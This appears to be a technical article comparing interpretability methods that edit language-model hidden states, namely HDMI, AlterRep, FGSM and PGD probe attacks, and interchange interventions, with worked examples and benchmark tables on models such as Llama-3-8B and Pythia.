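A simpler method would raise the target's score and ignore the source's. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this can shrink the margin between the two scores. Let d = w_are − w_is. If the edit has an L2 limit of ε, the largest possible gain in the margin is ε‖d‖, and a step of length ε along d achieves it. A step of the same length along w_are gains ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and w_are, so the margin shrinks when θ is more than 90 degrees.

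For example, let w_are = (1, 0), w_is = (2, 1) and h = (1, 1), with no constants. Then d = (−1, −1). With ε = 2, the two methods give:

| Edit | New state | Score of "are" | Score of "is" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Raise "are" only | (3, 1) | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Raise the margin | (−0.41, −0.41) | −0.41 | −1.24 | 0.83 |

Raising "are" alone raises "is" even more. The simpler method still worked fairly well in tests on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its completeness, or how fully the edit changed the property, was 0.74, compared with 0.94 for the margin. Selectivity, or how well the edit left another property unchanged, was 0.81 for both.

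The theorem covers only the comparison between the two words. In the example, the margin edit lowers both scores, so a third word with a score of 0 would now rank above both "are" and "is".

Without a limit, the edit can also go much further than it needs to. With α = 1, each step in the example raises the margin by 2, so two steps put "are" ahead. Thirty steps would raise the margin to 58 and move the state to (−29, −29). Real word vectors have different lengths, but the margin's slope at the last layer still never shrinks, so only the number of steps limits the edit.

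### The comparison with FGSM, PGD and AlterRep

Khorasani and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Like Canby and colleagues, they used validation probes and Wikipedia sentences about subjects and verbs. The table gives the results for those sentences. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
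|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| | FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| | PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| | FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| | PGD | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

The appendix gives PGD's Llama scores again in the Pythia column, which looks like a copying error, so the table uses the main results.

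HDMI has the highest reliability on both models, but the comparison favors it. HDMI is given the right pair of verbs for every test sentence, such as "locks" and "lock", while a probe attack is given only the goal of making the subject plural. The attacks' settings may also have been poor. Khorasani and colleagues list only three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10), whereas Canby and colleagues started at 0.005 and got reliability scores above 0.93 for FGSM and PGD on the somewhat larger Pythia-160M.

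The other test sentences came from CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) introduced in *CausalGym*. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and therefore need different next words. One of its tasks uses pairs like this:

- "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which needs a word such as "him"
- the same sentence with "who" in place of "that", which needs a full stop, because "who" already stands for the missing person

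Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency. The next table gives reliability on four of the twelve CausalGym tasks that Khorasani and colleagues used, with Llama's score before Pythia's.

| Task | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.967 / 0.969 | 0.907 / 0.505 | 0.908 / 0.658 | 0.365 / 0.922 |
| Subordination with a prepositional phrase | 0.946 / 0.848 | 0.930 / 0.697 | 0.968 / 0.235 | 0.691 / 0.414 |
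| Filler-gap, hierarchy | 0.914 / 1.000 | 0.911 / 0.907 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.907 / 1.000 |
| Filler-gap, subject (the example above) | 0.635 / 1.000 | 0.684 / 0.684 | 0.958 / 0.511 | 0.950 / 0.303 |

On Llama, FGSM did as well as HDMI overall, scoring higher on four of the twelve tasks, the same on four and lower on four. It failed badly on a filler-gap task with a prepositional phrase, where its completeness was 0.976 but its selectivity was only 0.050. On Pythia, it scored higher than HDMI on one task and lower on eight. Some of the probes for Pythia were only about 70% accurate at first, and HDMI doesn't depend on them.

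PGD's low scores on Llama look suspicious. On verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, FGSM reached a completeness of 1.00 and PGD only 0.37. Athalye and colleagues listed a one-step attack outperforming a many-step one as a warning sign of a faulty evaluation. But completeness is measured with a second probe, so PGD may instead have fitted its changes too closely to the probe it attacked.

Many of the perfect selectivity scores are weak evidence that an edit is selective. On CausalGym, selectivity measures whether an edit preserves the type of the last preposition before the predicted word. Every method scored exactly 1.0000 on four of the twelve tasks, on both models, probably because sentences such as "John walked because" contain no preposition, so the property never varies and an edit can't disturb it. Reliability on those tasks therefore depends only on completeness.

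### What a changed output shows

HDMI can make almost any word score higher than any other. For example, adding enough of w_dog − w_locks to the last hidden state makes "dog" outscore "locks" after "the boy with the keys", even in a model with random weights. The edit is built to change the output, so a changed output is no evidence that the model represents the subject's number.

Khorasani and colleagues avoid this circularity by using validation probes only to judge the edit. Davies and colleagues had used a probe to guide the edit and the model's output to judge it, and HDMI does the reverse. Its high completeness shows that moving a state towards "are" also makes a probe classify it as plural. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last hidden state must already separate singular verbs from plural ones, so a probe for the subject's number can do well there by detecting which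 verb form is about to appear. One could check this by running HDMI with two words unrelated to number and seeing whether the probe's prediction also changes.

A variant of HDMI for editing text looks ahead to later words and changes earlier hidden states to make the requested edits more likely. When Khorasani and colleagues asked it to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy and his bag, the model wrote that the boy "took her own bag" and began the next sentence with "She". They conclude that the encoded gender changed completely, and they attribute the unchanged "boy" to a failure of the lookahead. But the model may have written "She" only because it had just read "her", so the output doesn't establish that the encoded gender changed.

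Tests that attack a probe risk the opposite error, because the edit may change the information only in a copy that the later layers don't use.

Editing only the last layer can also miss information that matters earlier. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested models that name the emotion in a recording. In separate tests, it replaced the part of a hidden state that lies along the model's output directions and a part that lies outside them. In Qwen2-Audio, replacing the part outside had almost no effect at layer 16, its largest effect at layer 20, and a smaller effect near the output. The effect of replacing the part along the output directions kept growing towards the output.

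Even an edit that changes the answer through a genuine pathway doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that pathway. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied audio models whose hidden states encoded a speaker's tone of voice more fully than their answers expressed it. Adding the difference between two classes' average states to the hidden states moved the answers in the expected direction, so later layers could respond to a signal they had been underusing.

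### Copying states from real inputs

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another sentence instead of searching for it. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, then replaces part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) credits the technique to Geiger and colleagues in 2020. The usual score, which *PLOT* (2026) also uses, is the share of sentence pairs for which the model's output after the swap matches the prediction of a simple causal model of the task.

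The swap can replace a whole vector or only its component along one direction. If a is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h_base + (a·h_source − a·h_base) a

For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (−1, −2), the components along a are 2.0 and −2.2, so the new state is (2, 1) − 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.52, −2.36). In the earlier example, which used the same base state and direction, AlterRep with a multiplier of 4 moved the state much further, to (−4, −7). The swap uses a value the model produced, but combining it with the rest of the base state can still create an unnatural vector.

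Arora and colleagues used such swaps to compare ways of finding the direction a on 29 tasks, in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method had 400 training examples per task and was tested on another 100. They measured how much a swap raised the log odds of the source's next word relative to the base's. One method, DAS, trains the direction on the model's output.

They also ran a control in which the correct next words were the arbitrary "dog" and "give". No grammatical mechanism links these words to the sentences, so a method that succeeds here is forcing the output. The results are for Pythia-6.9B:

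| Source of the direction | Effect on log odds | Effect minus effect on the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rise of 3.42 multiplies the odds by about 31. DAS had by far the largest effect, but it lost most of its advantage after the subtraction and scored below the probe. It even found effects in an untrained model. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs explains much of DAS's advantage. They call the last column "selectivity", but it measures something different from what Canby and colleagues call selectivity.

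This control is directly relevant to HDMI, which has the same access to the output and can use a new direction for every pair of words. Khorasani and colleagues took their sentences from CausalGym but did not run its control.

The methods also need different data:

| Method | Data needed to make the edit |
|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on a probe | Sentences labelled with the property, to train the probe |
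| HDMI | A source word and a target word for each sentence |
| Swapping a whole hidden state | A second sentence that differs in the property, with matching positions |
| Swapping along one direction | The same pairs, plus labelled examples to find the direction; DAS also needs the word each swap should produce |

HDMI needs the least preparation, but only for properties that determine the choice between words you can name in advance. The IsA relation, for example, has no obvious word for its absence. Whichever method makes the edits, checking them with validation probes still requires labelled sentences.

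### Features that a probe reads and features that move the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far a probe and a model's output depend on the same features. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

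A sparse autoencoder split the hidden state into 16,384 features, each with a direction and an activation, which is how strongly the feature is present. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's weights, then separately by the average size of the gradient of a margin, the score for "True" minus the score for "False". HDMI follows the same kind of margin. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, but the rank correlation across features was just 0.10.

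They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer changed. The figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest output gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
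| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Choosing features by the output's gradient alone did no better. A steep gradient means a small change to a feature would matter, but removing the feature does nothing if it is inactive. A feature's contribution to the probe's score also depends on its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5.

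The first row therefore limits the paper's title claim. Its features came from the probe's score, without any gradient from the output, and removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). The probe pointed to information that affected the answers, but its weights alone did not reliably show which features carried that information. These results come from one layer of one model.

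A more serious problem for attacks on probes is that a probe's largest weights depend on how it was regularised. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on the same task with different amounts of regularisation, and all had training accuracies of at least 98%. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unregularised probe, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under weak regularisation and only about 4 under the strongest. FGSM would move the hidden state differently for each of these probes, although their accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularised probes favour features that fail under intervention. One of its tests swaps a probe's direction between prompts about people born in different decades and checks whether Llama-2-7B's answer changes to match the source prompt.

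### Accurate probes without selective control

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for directions that models trained on images use when they reason about space in text. They took the difference between the average hidden states for text and for images, then removed some or all of each hidden state's component along that direction. If a model uses the direction for spatial reasoning, accuracy should fall on tasks such as following navigation directions on a grid, but not on logic tasks such as evaluating "True and False".

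BAGEL, one of their models, has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, both connected to the same language model. For the understanding pathway, a probe of the full hidden state told the two kinds of task apart with at least 99.9% accuracy. That alone proves little, because the tasks use different words. In a better test, which used only the grid task, the probe predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind its starting point. It was 82.5% accurate, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer, so the hidden state encoded something about the route.

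A probe using only the text-image direction also told the tasks apart with 72.9% accuracy at layer 27. Removing 30% of the component along that direction in layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Accuracy fell 7.3 percentage points less on the spatial tasks than on the logic tasks, a difference that was not significant. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and 32.3 on the logic tasks. In the generation pathway, however, removing half of the component along a single direction lowered accuracy by 16.8 points more on the spatial tasks than on the logic tasks.

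BAGEL may still use the spatial information in its understanding pathway despite these null results, because the researchers removed directions that separate text from images, not the directions that the probe for the route's endpoint had learned. They think the information is mixed with abilities the model needs for other tasks.

Qwen3-VL-8B, another model in the study, showed the opposite mismatch. Removing its text-image direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%, while accuracy on a logic task rose by two points. A probe of that direction was 54.0% accurate at telling the grid task from the Boolean task, worse than the 82.5% average for random directions. The comparison is imperfect, because the probe had to identify the grid task and removing the direction hardly affected that task. Still, a researcher who chose directions by this probe's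 accuracy would have discarded the one with the largest effect.
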